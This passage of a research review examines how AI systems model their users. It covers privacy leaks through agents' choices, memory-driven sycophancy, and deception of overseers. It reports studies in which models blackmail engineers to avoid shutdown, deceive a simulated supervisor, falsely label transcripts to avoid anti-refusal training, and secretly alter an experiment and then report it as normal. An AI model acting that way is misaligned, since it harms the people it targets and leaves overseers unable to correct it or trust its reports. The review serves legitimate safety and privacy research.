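The tests so far start from a person's text. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, studied what an outsider can learn about a person from an agent that acts for them. The outsider, such as a business the agent contacts, cannot see the agent's memory or ask about it. It can only make ordinary requests and watch what the agent chooses. If the agent picks vegetarian restaurants and later vegetarian catering, although neither request mentioned diet, its user is probably vegetarian.

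Their method, UMPeek, chooses requests that help distinguish competing explanations. The researchers scored its guesses with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a method cannot score well by guessing everything. UMPeek scored 0.619 and the best earlier method scored 0.100. On memory services from Google, Amazon and the company Mem0, UMPeek scored 0.500 after at most three requests, compared with 0.180 for the next best method. That test used 20 invented user histories per service and included only facts that the service had definitely kept. It shows that stored facts can leak, but it does not measure how often this happens to real users.

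How much an agent's choices reveal about a user depends on how much the agent's information about that user affects those choices. Suppose one in ten of an agent's users is in debt, and the agent asks to pay monthly for 80% of indebted users and 20% of the others. A landlord who sees the agent ask to pay monthly can raise the probability that its user is in debt from 10% to 31% (odds of 1:9 to 4:9). After three such choices, if they are independent, the probability is 88% (64:9). If the agent asked equally often for both groups, the landlord would learn nothing about the user's debt from the request, however much the agent had stored about its user.

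An inference is not harmful just because it affects the system's choices. If only Ruth sees the cheaper hotels, the system has told her nothing she did not know. She is harmed when someone who does not know about the debt sees a choice that depends on it, or when the choice itself disadvantages her. A system can therefore expose Ruth without writing down any private facts.

One defence the researchers tried resembles a test for causal use. It compares the agent's choice with the one it would make without the user's information, and withholds the choice when too much evidence about the user has accumulated. On one benchmark this lowered UMPeek's score to 0.172, compared with 0.503 and 0.631 under two defences that checked each response. Task performance also fell, to 0.155 compared with 0.273 and 0.236. No setting stopped the leak without making the agent less useful. This is unsurprising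 because the choices that reveal Ruth's needs are often the ones that meet them.

### Norms a model represents but does not follow

A system can also reveal a secret by telling it to the wrong person. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) examined whether four small open models represent the difference between proper and improper sharing. Its examples varied the kind of information, the recipient and the conditions of sharing. For instance, a friend who knows a secret may discuss it with the person who confided it but not with a colleague.

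Probes separated proper from improper sharing almost perfectly on the researchers' own examples. On a separate benchmark, the best probe scored 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet when Llama-3.1-8B played characters who knew a secret, it disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 scenarios. Sharing was appropriate in half the scenarios, so the disclosure rate in the other half may have been much higher.

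The researchers conclude that the model represents the norm but fails to act on it. The evidence is a little weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the probes read activations while the model was judging whether sharing was appropriate, but it leaked information while playing a role. It may not have formed the same judgement in both cases. However, steering the model by adding directions for all three features of the situation cut disclosures from 42.5% to 5%, so the representation can influence behaviour even if the model normally makes little use of it.

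When information about a person affects what an AI system does, it can protect that person's privacy as well as harm it. Ruth is safer if her debt does not affect what an agent tells her sister. She is also safer if the agent represents that her sister should not know about the debt and this affects what it tells her.

### Identifiability in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which relate to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous data. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidance on the difference, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft is open for comment until 30 October 2026.

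Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, data can be presumed anonymous if no one can isolate a person's record, link it to other information about the same person, or infer things about the person from it. Regulators first set out these three tests in 2014. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that isolating a record means distinguishing it precisely enough to treat that person differently, and that a probable link counts as a link.

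Summaries of the third test differ on which inferences count. Sidley describes inferences accurate enough to identify someone or single them out, while McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* describes any specific and meaningful inference about the person. On the broader reading, inferring that a record's subject is in debt could count even if the debt did not help to identify her.

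Whether data are personal can also depend on who holds them. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, collected comments from people who had lost money when a Spanish bank failed. It passed some to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, meaning without the information needed to identify who wrote them. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that such data can be personal data for the agency, which can identify the writers, without being personal data for a recipient that cannot. But the agency's duty to tell people where their comments might go depended on whether the agency could identify them when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could do so later.

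The court applied the data protection rules for EU institutions, and the EDPB's draft guidance applies the same approach to the GDPR. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR that affect the definition of personal data. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) reports that the regulators objected in February. SKW Schwarz (2026), a German law firm, described the negotiations over the changes as still under way when it summarised the EDPB's draft.

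Suppose Ruth's hospital sends a contractor her comments about night shifts under a code number instead of her name. The hospital can look up the code, but whether the contractor can identify her depends on the means it is reasonably likely to use. Those means now include AI agents that can identify some authors from their writing for a few dollars, so data that were anonymous to a contractor in 2020 may not be anonymous now.

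Specificity is measured by comparing a person with matched controls, so traits that isolate her record in a dataset may not be specific to her. If Ruth is the only night nurse in a small dataset, her group traits isolate her record, but they would not distinguish her from Naomi, who has the same traits and is not in the dataset. The legal test depends on the particular dataset and on who holds it. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, adds that even a unique record need not be personal data for a holder who cannot use its uniqueness to treat the person differently. The law also protects Ruth's group traits once they are attached to her. An "in debt" note on her named account is personal data, no matter how many other people are in debt.

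### Where the hypothesis holds

The hypothesis that privacy harm requires specific information holds for re-identification. If the information a system has about Ruth fits a thousand other people in the pool equally well, the system can't reliably pick out her record or put her name to it.

It is wrong about privacy in general. A system can harm someone whose identity is already known by inferring their traits, leaking information through an agent's choices, or disclosing information to the wrong person. A group profile is enough for any of these. For leaks through choices, the necessary criterion is causal use, which the earlier predictions listed only as an aggravating factor.

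The two kinds of harm often occur together. Ko and colleagues had an agent identify people from search histories that AOL released in 2006. They confirmed ten names, and searches about illness, debt or family trouble could then be tied to a person. Specific details can identify someone and so expose a damaging secret, even one that millions of people share.

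## Tests of memory and of changing a belief about a user

An agent's choice of restaurants can reveal that its user is vegetarian because the agent has kept that fact from earlier conversations. Keeping the fact (persistence) is a separate ability from detecting that the user has started eating meat (updating), and a system can be good at one and bad at the other.

### Keeping without revising, and revising without keeping

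*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of persistence without updating. A user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg without saying that the cycling has stopped. If the assistant then suggests a cycle route, it has kept the old fact but failed to revise it.

For updating without lasting persistence, consider an assistant that recommends flights over several rounds and forgets the user when the session ends. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses such a task, in which the user has a fixed preference and picks one of three flights each round. Bayes' rule sets the standard for good updating:

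P(θ | D) ∝ P(D | θ) P(θ)

Here θ is a possible preference and D is the list of choices so far. Suppose Ruth is equally likely to care most about price or about speed. People who care about price choose the cheapest flight 80% of the time, and people who care about speed choose it 30% of the time. If Ruth picks the cheapest flight once, the probability that she cares about price rises from 50% to 73%. If she picks it again, the probability rises to 88%. Updating always needs some persistence, because the assistant has to keep her choices, or the belief based on them, for as long as the session lasts.

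Engineers can also build the two abilities as separate parts. The design in *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) has an estimate of the user's current condition, which changes from turn to turn, and a separate memory for concrete facts.

### How a memory feature works

A memory feature usually has four steps. Software extracts facts from a conversation, stores them, retrieves some of them when a new request arrives, and places those in the model's context. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, write this as

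M = Extract(D), R(q) = Retrieve(q, M), y = G(q, R(q))

where D is now the past conversations, M the stored memories, q the new request and y the reply. The language model G stays the same throughout. It "remembers" Ruth only because it reads text about her.

Products carry out these steps differently. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can extract memories at every turn, whereas Claude does so at the end of a session. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all seem to put a fixed list of memories into the context at the start of each conversation, so they skip the search step. The memory services MemOS and Zep search their stores for entries related to the request. Personal agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent write their own notes, including a profile of the user and instructions they can reuse in later tasks.

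### Where a false or outdated belief survives

A system can introduce a mistake when it writes a memory. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, found that in 38.8% of runs, personal agents recorded a user's claim with more authority than the user had given it. In 25.0% of runs, the memory left out that the claim came from the user. If Ruth says she sometimes thinks budgeting is pointless, the agent might record that budgeting does not work for her.

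A memory that was true when stored can also go out of date. If Ruth moves to day shifts, the note that she agrees to things after a night shift no longer helps predict when she will say yes. Her message about the new rota doesn't mention that note, so the system has to work out the connection.

Retrieval can then favour the old note. *PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated memory may remain highly relevant to a request, so a search for relevant text will still find it. In one test by Xiang and colleagues, users had changed a preference during earlier conversations. In 71% of cases, the memory system LightMem, used with the small model Qwen3-8B, retrieved only the old preference.

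Even when the new information reaches the context, the model may not use it. Another system, A-Mem, retrieved both the old and the new preference in 99% of cases, but the model's answers were right only 24% of the time. With the memory service Mem0, answers were right 53% of the time when it retrieved only the new preference and 26% when it retrieved both. The two Mem0 figures come from different questions, so the old preference may not explain the whole gap.

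Chao and colleagues tested the whole process with 400 scenarios like the broken leg, placed in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested each scenario in three ways. For the broken leg, they asked whether the user still cycles to work, asked for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and asked for a commuting plan. The best model passed 55.2% of these tests. Models often accepted the outdated assumption when a question contained it.

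The researchers designed the changes to be hard to notice, so the results don't estimate how often systems make errors in everyday use. Some of the required inferences also seem debatable. In one scenario, someone who has settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the system is supposed to conclude that the person has moved. A careful assistant might first ask whether the person is on holiday.

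### When a different person takes over the conversation

The switch experiment in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* tested whether a model updates its belief about a user without any memory store. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote conversations in which the first two user messages came from one age group and the next three from another. The change was explicit in 48 conversations, as when a child went to bed and his mother took over the computer, while in another 48 the new user started typing unannounced. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B classified the user as a child, adolescent, adult or older adult.

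The probe's reading changed to the new user's age group almost immediately after an announced switch. After an unannounced switch, the change took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age group.

The experiment covered one trait in one small model, with only 12 conversations per new age group in each condition. The synthetic dialogues also made some switches easy to detect, such as one from a teddy bear's button eye to a memo about project deadlines. The experimenter stopped counting once the probe gave the right group, so a reading that later flipped back would still have counted as a success. Because the new user sent only three messages, the experiment could not have recorded a long delay.

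The fast change could reflect good updating, or it could reflect the lack of any lasting model of the user, since a system without one would just follow the latest message. Researchers can tell these apart by varying how much evidence comes before the switch. Suppose a message about dinosaurs is ten times as likely to come from a child as from an adult. If the earlier messages gave odds of 9 to 1 that the user was an adult, the message should raise the probability of a child to 53%. If they gave odds of 999 to 1, the probability should rise to only 1%, ignoring the chance that someone else has taken over. Every conversation in the experiment had two messages before the switch, so the experiment could not show whether earlier evidence slowed the change.

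Another test would switch users and then bring the first one back. If Ruth's nine-year-old nephew borrows her laptop, the system should start a second record rather than change the age in Ruth's. When Ruth returns, a system with a lasting model of her should go back to her old record as soon as it recognises her.

Other evidence suggests that activations often follow the current text. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model's representation of whether a statement is true could flip within a few turns, even when researchers replayed a script written by another model. Representations of general information unrelated to the conversation mostly stayed the same. The paper did not study models of users, but its results fit the earlier finding that Qwen3-8B looked up a user's opinion in an old message instead of carrying a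 summary forward. If these results hold more widely, a system's lasting information about Ruth will mostly be in its saved text.

### Memory and sycophancy

Most recent tests of harm from memory measure sycophancy. This is a simple case of a system using what it knows about a person to tell her what she wants to hear, though agreeing with someone is not always manipulation.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) has the most realistic data of these studies. Thirty-eight US students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 queries each on average. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without information from those conversations, and checked whether the advice found any fault with the person asking. A memory profile of the student increased uncritical agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet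 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1.

Some of this effect did not depend on the user, since synthetic conversations unrelated to the student increased agreement by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini. Political explanations, however, moved towards a student's own views only when the model could infer those views correctly. This mirroring therefore required accurate information about the student, though only at the level of a group trait.

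*PersistBench* gave 18 models lists of invented memories followed by a question. In 200 samples the memories were irrelevant to the question, and in another 200 they contained a belief that should not have affected the answer. The median failure rates were 53% for using irrelevant memories and about 97% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 did best, with 4% and 59%.

These rates are high partly because the researchers searched for samples that made other models fail, and counted a sample as a failure if any of three answers failed. The controls are more informative because they show that the content of the memories mattered. On a subset of samples, replacing the memories with ones from other samples lowered the sycophancy failure rate from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%. But the replacements were random rather than matched, so the test cannot show that the memories had to be specific to one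 person.

### The same information with and without persistence

Comparing a model that has memories with one that has none changes both what the model knows and whether that information was kept from an earlier conversation. To isolate the effect of persistence, a test has to give the system the same information in both conditions and vary only whether that information is kept for the later conversation.

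| Test | What it compares | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Memories, other people's memories, or none | The information |
| Jain and colleagues | Past conversations, a memory profile, or neither | The information and its form |
| Xiang and colleagues | No memory, the full earlier dialogue, or a memory system | The information, then its form |
| Bensal and colleagues | The full conversation or memories extracted from it | The form |
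| Mao and colleagues | Claims the agent saved or did not save | Persistence, though the agent chose what to save |

Mao and colleagues ran the closest test. Their agents chatted for five turns with a user who made a questionable claim, such as that nobody should ever discard belongings. The researchers then erased the conversation and started a new session with only the agent's own notes. They ran 1,600 tasks with each of 16 models in two agent frameworks. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. Comparing runs of the same task narrowed the gap from 32.5 to 28.4 percentage points.

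The agents chose which claims to save, so this was not a randomised comparison. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims that users presented as signed notes but only 23% of those presented as opinions, and the presentation could also affect later answers. A cleaner test would delete a random half of the saved notes.

The researchers tried to stop one model, MiniMax-M3, from saving claims. With a strong instruction against it, Hermes-Agent's save rate fell from 22.8% to 14.2%, and later failures fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. The lower save rate explains only about 2 points of the 6-point drop in failures. Unsaved claims led to failure 30.0% of the time, which implies about 53% for saved ones. Multiplying that 23-point difference by the 8.6-point drop in the save rate gives about 2 points. The instruction probably also made the agent more cautious about what it wrote, since the remaining notes overstated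 claims less often.

Once a note exists, correcting it prevents more failures than taking back the claim in conversation. In follow-up tasks on the same subject, failures under Hermes-Agent fell from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user took back the claim, and to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to edit or delete the note.

How a system stores information can also matter a great deal. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user held a mistaken belief. They then asked a related question, giving the model either the whole conversation or memories that Mem0, MemOS or Zep had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that answered correctly without either switched to the user's mistaken answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation, 18.1% with Zep and 41.2% with Mem0. On science questions, the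 rate rose only from 1.1% with the full conversation to between 2.6% and 3.7% with extracted memories.

The loss of the assistant's side of the conversation seems to explain much of this. When the assistant had pushed back on the user's belief instead of supporting it, Zep's sycophancy rate on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, while Mem0's fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. But if the user also accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. Retraction had a much larger effect here than on the personal agents, perhaps because the user retracted the belief before the system wrote its memories.

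The wording around a memory also contributed to sycophancy. With extracted memories, the sycophancy rate was 31.2% when the prompt presented them as memories and 20.0% when it presented them as earlier chat. Replacing Mem0's extraction with a summary of similar length that kept both sides of the conversation lowered its rate from 41.0% to 12.8%. So a memory feature doesn't have to increase sycophancy this much.

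In *MemSyco-Bench*, most of the loss of accuracy on factual questions came from having the user's mistaken belief in the context, rather than from using a memory system. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of these questions correctly with no memory, 62% with the full earlier dialogue and 56 to 63% with seven memory systems. But when a user's preference had changed, the model relied on the outdated one 16% of the time with the full dialogue, 41% with Mem0 and 49% with LightMem.

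### What memory adds to each harm

Memory's clearest effect on manipulation is to create more opportunities for it. Suppose Ruth mentions in one chat out of twenty that she agrees to things after a night shift. A chatbot without memory can try to exploit this only in that chat, while one with memory can also try in every later chat. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 64%.

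Memory could also make each attempt stronger. A system could use it to combine the timing of Ruth's shifts with her guilt about her sister, or to repeat her own opinion to her weeks later as if it were independent advice. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, an agent's decluttering guide for a client recommended the user's own keep-everything method. These mechanisms are plausible, but the benchmarks scored the systems' answers, not changes in people's beliefs, so they are better evidence that memory makes attempts more frequent than that it makes them stronger.

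Memory has a more distinctive effect on privacy harm, because it links facts that a person disclosed separately. Ruth might give her birthday in a chat about horoscopes, her town in one about buses and her job in one about sleep. None of these chats identifies her, but a memory file containing all three facts might. The same facts in one long chat would be just as identifying, so the harm comes from linking them to the same person, which is part of persistence.

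Good updating does not remove this risk. *PACMI* keeps outdated memories as historical records because they can still be useful, so a system could correctly stop treating Ruth as indebted but retain the fact that she once was. Even after two rounds of requests to edit or delete notes, about three quarters of the saved claims in Mao and colleagues' experiment remained in some form, though later answers relied on them less.

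For an AI system trying to deceive one overseer over a long period, updating its beliefs about the overseer seems harder than remembering past exchanges. Current systems can easily keep a record of what the overseer was told, but *STALE* suggests that they often miss changes nobody states outright. An overseer who becomes suspicious halfway through a long task may not say so either.

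## Deception: tests with named researchers and simulated supervisors

A system that deceives one particular overseer must treat that person differently from other overseers. Researchers can test for this by changing the overseer while keeping the task the same. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues did this with the names of real AI researchers, although their tasks did not measure deception. Other researchers have built simulations in which models deceive or threaten an overseer, but they did not test whether the models would have treated a different overseer differently.

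### Changing the name and keeping the task

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude 280 user identities, 70 in each of four groups:

- famous people in AI, including 23 safety researchers
- unknown people in AI, with invented identities but the same employers as the famous ones
- famous people outside AI, such as actors, singers and footballers
- invented members of the US public, who served as the baseline

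Each unknown AI person combined a famous person's employer with a name from the baseline group. For example, Kyle Joffrion appeared once as a student and once as an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. The MIRI Joffrion has Yudkowsky's employer and the student's name, so a comparison with either of them changes the name or the employer but not both.

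The experiment ran in Claude Code, where the identity appeared in the user's e-mail address, a folder name and a memory file. Every user then brought the same items, about 100 for each of four tasks:

- Claude chose what it would do in an ethical dilemma, such as whether to give a food voucher to a starving person who was not on the list, and said how confident it was that it would really act that way.
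- It estimated its chance of solving a very hard exam question, without trying to solve it.
- It graded an AI system's answer from 1 to 10.
- It responded to a request that might or might not be harmful. Another model, which could not see the user's identity, judged whether the response refused, gave real help or showed suspicion.

A good answer to any of these four tasks should not depend on who is asking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading, and Claude Sonnet 5 did the other three tasks.

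### Small averages and large individual effects

Claude's confidence in its own behaviour was 1.4 percentage points lower with famous people in AI than with the baseline group. Its estimated chance of solving the exam questions was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. Unknown people with the same employers had smaller effects in the same direction. Famous people outside AI had almost no effect on Claude's confidence in its behaviour, so fame alone does not explain the result.

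The effects were much larger for a few people than on average. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5.0 points. Averages for ordinary users had a standard deviation of about 0.63 points, or √(0.45² + 0.44²), where 0.45 is from sampling noise and 0.44 is from lasting differences between users. Askell's result was therefore nearly eight standard deviations from the baseline. Lasting differences were about three and a half times as large among famous AI people as among ordinary users.

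The researchers also ranked all 280 identities by the average size of their effects across five measures. Safety researchers took the top five places and eight of the top ten, with Askell first.

Whether Claude became more or less trusting of a famous person depended on who the person was. It showed suspicion towards Askell 7.3 points less often than towards the baseline group, and gave her real help 8.1 points more often. With Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising language models, it showed suspicion 14 points more often than with the baseline group and gave real help 13 points less often. Claude refused famous AI people outright about as often as it refused the baseline group.

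These differences in suspicion are less certain than the difference in confidence. Sampling noise in the suspicion rate for one person had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The suspicion rate for Askell fell by 11 points when the researchers used her published e-mail address, but by only 3.3 when they used one constructed from her name and employer. The model may recognise the published address more easily, but some of that gap could be noise. The researchers only varied a name in the prompt, so these results are not evidence about the people themselves.

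### Other models and other people

The researchers ran the behaviour and grading tasks on 24 models from six families to see whether the effect was specific to Claude Sonnet. They compared Askell with two invented Anthropic employees and two invented people with Gmail addresses. The table shows how often models gave lower numbers with Askell than with the Gmail users.

| Measure | Models that went lower | Statistically significant |
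|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its own behaviour | 22 of 24 | 16 |
| Grade for a quoted answer | 21 of 24 | 13 |
| Grade for an answer presented as the model's own | 22 of 24 | 12 |

No model had a significant effect in the opposite direction. Many models also reacted to an Anthropic address with an unknown name, though less strongly and less consistently, so the employer accounts for some of the differences in the table.

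The researchers then tested all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, using a plain prompt instead of Claude Code. Famous AI people again lowered the model's confidence, by 1.39 points with constructed addresses and 1.64 with published ones. But the largest effects came from different people, with Yudkowsky ranked first and Askell 45th. The researchers no longer found significant differences in suspicion for individuals.

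Angel Diaz, an invented employee of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ranked second. The model cannot have learned anything about this person in training, so the high rank must come from the employer, the name's general associations or chance. Ranking near the top is therefore poor evidence that a model has recognised someone. Yudkowsky's result is more convincing because it was much larger, at 3.41 standard deviations compared with 2.40 for Diaz.

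### Effects that the reasoning seldom mentions

An auditor may not be able to detect this behaviour by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. In the main Claude experiment, a second model read summaries of the reasoning and found a mention of the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). The full reasoning may have contained more mentions, but Claude Sonnet's developer makes only summaries available.

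The effect did not require written reasoning. When the researchers turned reasoning off, confidence still fell by 5.02 points with Askell's constructed address and 4.84 with her published one, almost the same as with reasoning on.

In the comparison of 24 models, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 63%, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%. Reading the reasoning would therefore reveal the effect in some models but not others.

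### A model of one person, but no deception

The study shows both specificity and causal use more clearly than any experiment described so far. The model's answers differed between Askell and the invented Anthropic employees, although only the name and address changed, so the model must have used something it associated with her name.

The model could still have used a group trait, such as "well-known alignment researcher". In a separate test, the researchers gave 32 invented employees of leading AI companies different job descriptions. When the description said the user tests AI models for misaligned behaviour, confidence fell by 3.82 points on average, more than for the average famous person. Without written reasoning, that effect shrank to 1.70 points, whereas the effect of famous names kept at least 80% of its size. The two effects therefore seem to work partly in different ways. Another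 famous alignment researcher at Anthropic would still be a better control for Askell.

The experiment did not require persistence in the sense of remembering earlier meetings, because Claude had learned about the famous people in training and their names or addresses were enough to make that information relevant. The tasks also did not require Claude to revise that information, so the study did not test updating.

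Ruth is not famous, so a model could tell her apart from similar nurses only from what it learned in her messages, her files or an earlier meeting. For most overseers, then, specificity may depend on persistence, although it did not for Askell.

The study also did not establish deception. If Claude gives a researcher a lower estimate of its ability than it gives a student, one of the two estimates is probably less accurate. The researchers did not check the estimates by having Claude solve the exam questions, so Claude could have been understating its ability to the researcher or overstating it to the student. Even a clear understatement would be deception only if the false belief it created served some goal.

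Most of the change in the answers was a general shift in level, which does not look like fitting a story to a listener. For 87 of the 100 dilemmas, the researchers found no reliable change in how the dilemma ranked against the others. Grading changed more, with reliable differences for 28 of 100 quoted answers. Three of four detailed grading guides written by AI models removed the gap between famous and ordinary users, and asking for objective scores narrowed it. Early trials of tasks with clearer right answers, such as judging whether a model had cheated, found no effect. A preference for caution around experts would explain this pattern at least as well as an attempt to mislead them.

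### A supervisor whose trust can rise and fall

In *LH-DECEPTION*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied deception over a long series of tasks. One model, the performer, worked through 14 linked consulting tasks for a fictional startup, with up to three attempts at each. Another model, the supervisor, checked the performer's work and gave feedback.

The supervisor kept scores for trust, satisfaction and comfort, each starting at 0 and ranging from −1 to 1. Trust was a running judgement of the performer's honesty. Satisfaction mostly concerned the current piece of work and determined whether the task was complete. The supervisor could not reveal the scores, but it was instructed to raise concerns about honesty when trust fell. It also kept the most recent exchanges and summaries of older ones, so it could notice contradictions.

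In about half of the tasks, an outside event put pressure on the performer. For instance, investors might threaten to withdraw their money unless a report arrived within two weeks. After all the tasks, a third model, the auditor, read the whole history and judged each exchange for false statements, concealment and evasive answers.

The researchers ran each of 11 performer models 20 times. The table gives results for six of them.

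| Performer | Exchanges judged deceptive | Supervisor's average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 0.46 |
| o3 | 41% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | −0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | 79% | −0.90 |

All 11 models came out between November 2024 and August 2025, so the rates describe older systems. The rates also depend on the task. When the researchers replaced the startup with plans for a student hackathon, o4-mini's rate rose from 31% to 56% and GPT-4o's from 64% to 89%.

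In general, models that deceived more often earned less trust, with a correlation of about −0.8 across the 11 averages. There were exceptions, such as gpt-oss-120b, which deceived more often than GPT-4o but kept more of the supervisor's trust. The correlation is partly a result of the design, because the supervisor and the auditor shared the rule that presenting outside data as the company's own counts as deception. Successful deception should leave trust high, so low trust suggests that the supervisor often noticed.

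The models usually deceived more often under greater pressure. DeepSeek V3.1's deception rate rose from 21% under low pressure to 48% under critical pressure. GPT-4o's rose from 46% under low pressure to 65% under high pressure, then fell to 51% under critical pressure. The estimates are too uncertain to confirm that the fall is real, though in some of the critical cases GPT-4o responded to the event by stressing the need for reliable evidence.

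The auditor's judgements were reasonably reliable. On 155 exchanges, its agreement with human experts was 0.732, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It is less clear whether the performers were deceiving or just making mistakes. The researchers told the auditor to count something as deception only if an intent to mislead was plausible, but they had no comparison condition in which false statements brought no benefit. Models that needed more attempts also deceived more (a correlation of 0.72), so weak ability could have caused some of the false statements.

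### Did the performer track this supervisor?

Some false statements made sense only as part of a longer history. For four models, the share of exchanges the auditor flagged was 2 to 13 percentage points higher when it could read the history than when it saw only the step after an event. In one run, Qwen3 cited documents from earlier tasks without saying where they came from, and the supervisor approved the work. In the next task, Qwen3 attributed an invented statistic to a company file.

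This may have happened because the performer learned what its supervisor would accept, or because it became careless as the tasks accumulated. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether Qwen3 would have invented the statistic for a stricter supervisor. The experiment did not test that, because GPT-5-mini played the supervisor throughout, with the same instructions and the same standard for completing a task.

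The examples in the paper give some evidence against close tracking of the supervisor. The supervisor told Gemini 2.5 Pro to name the earlier round whenever it cited an old document. Gemini later said it had adopted the supervisor's standards for tracing sources, then made the same mistake again. Gemini had kept some information about the complaint, since its false assurance addressed it. But a performer with a good model of this supervisor would have expected another check and fixed the citation. Xu and colleagues report that performers frequently ignored feedback.

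The simulation therefore shows repeated deception during a long working relationship, but not that the performer needed a model of one particular supervisor or revised such a model as the supervisor's trust changed.

### Leverage from one private fact

A system can also influence an overseer by threatening them. In 2025 Anthropic published simulations in which models working as company agents faced being shut down. In one example, the model used private facts about an employee as leverage to stop the shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers in up to 96% of runs.

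The model had read the private facts once, in its context. It did not need to remember earlier dealings with the employee or track how the employee's beliefs changed. If Ruth planned to switch off her hospital's AI system, the system could likewise learn from one letter where the rent money really came from and threaten to tell her sister.

Such a threat requires causal use, because without the fact the system would have nothing to threaten Ruth with. It also requires some specificity, because the system has to know that Ruth is hiding the loan from her sister, which isn't true of every night nurse with a debt and a sister. But the system needs only this one fact, and the same threat would work on anyone with the same secret.

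The simulation is a counterexample to the broad idea that a system must study an overseer over time to gain power over them. It is not strictly a counterexample to the narrower claim about deception, because a threat can work without causing a false belief. It fits better under targeted manipulation, which already requires causal use.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail in this simulation. Anthropic found that training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas was enough to bring the rate to zero. Those conversations were quite different from the blackmail test, which suggests that the models did not just memorise the right answer. But the score covers only one set of scenarios, and a model that recognises a famous test may behave differently elsewhere.

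In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in simulations with more recent models. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. A single private fact was enough for blackmail in both this run and the 2025 simulation, although here the user wanted the threat, while in 2025 the model made it to protect itself.

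### A lie, a threat and a long deception

The claim that deceiving an overseer requires a model of them that persists and updates covers cases with different requirements. The table separates a single lie, a threat based on one fact, and a deception that continues across meetings with an overseer who can learn the truth elsewhere.

| | Single lie | Threat based on one fact | Deception across meetings |
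|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Not needed | One fact beyond group traits | Needed |
| Causal use | Needed only if the lie is fitted to the overseer | Needed | Needed |
| Persistence | Not needed | Not needed beyond the current context | Needed, unless the overseer supplies the record |
| Updating | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Observed in experiments? | Yes | Yes, in simulations | No clear case |

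Single lies are easy to find. One is the false booking claim that chatbots learned to make from simulated approval. Lynch and colleagues found another, which did not involve any particular overseer, when they asked models to label whether a second model had followed its operator's instructions. The second model had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

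Claude Opus 4.8 gave a false label 74.4% of the time when the prompt said that label would be used to train future models not to refuse. The rate fell to 3.3% when the prompt said the same label would discourage compliance instead. The transcripts were the same in both cases, so most of the false labels were probably not honest mistakes. The model needed an aim and an opportunity, but no information about whoever would rely on the label.

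It is less clear whether models tailor a lie to a particular overseer. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. In one of those 11 runs, it had read the team's messages and reasoned about how particular colleagues would respond to open resistance. Information about those colleagues seems to have affected what it did. But its report that the work had gone normally would have misled anyone on the team, and it admitted the change once the project lead asked specific questions.

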